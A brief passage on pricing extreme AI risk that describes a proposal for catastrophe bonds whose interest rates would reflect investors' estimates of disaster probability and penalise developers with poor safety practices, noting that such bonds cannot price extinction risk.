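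Investors could supply a probability. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Buyers who thought the disaster likely would demand more interest, so the interest rate would roughly show how likely they thought it was. Developers with poor safety practices would pay a surcharge, giving them a reason to improve.

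A bond like this can't put a price on the risk of extinction, because no investor would demand extra interest for a loss that nobody would be alive to bear.
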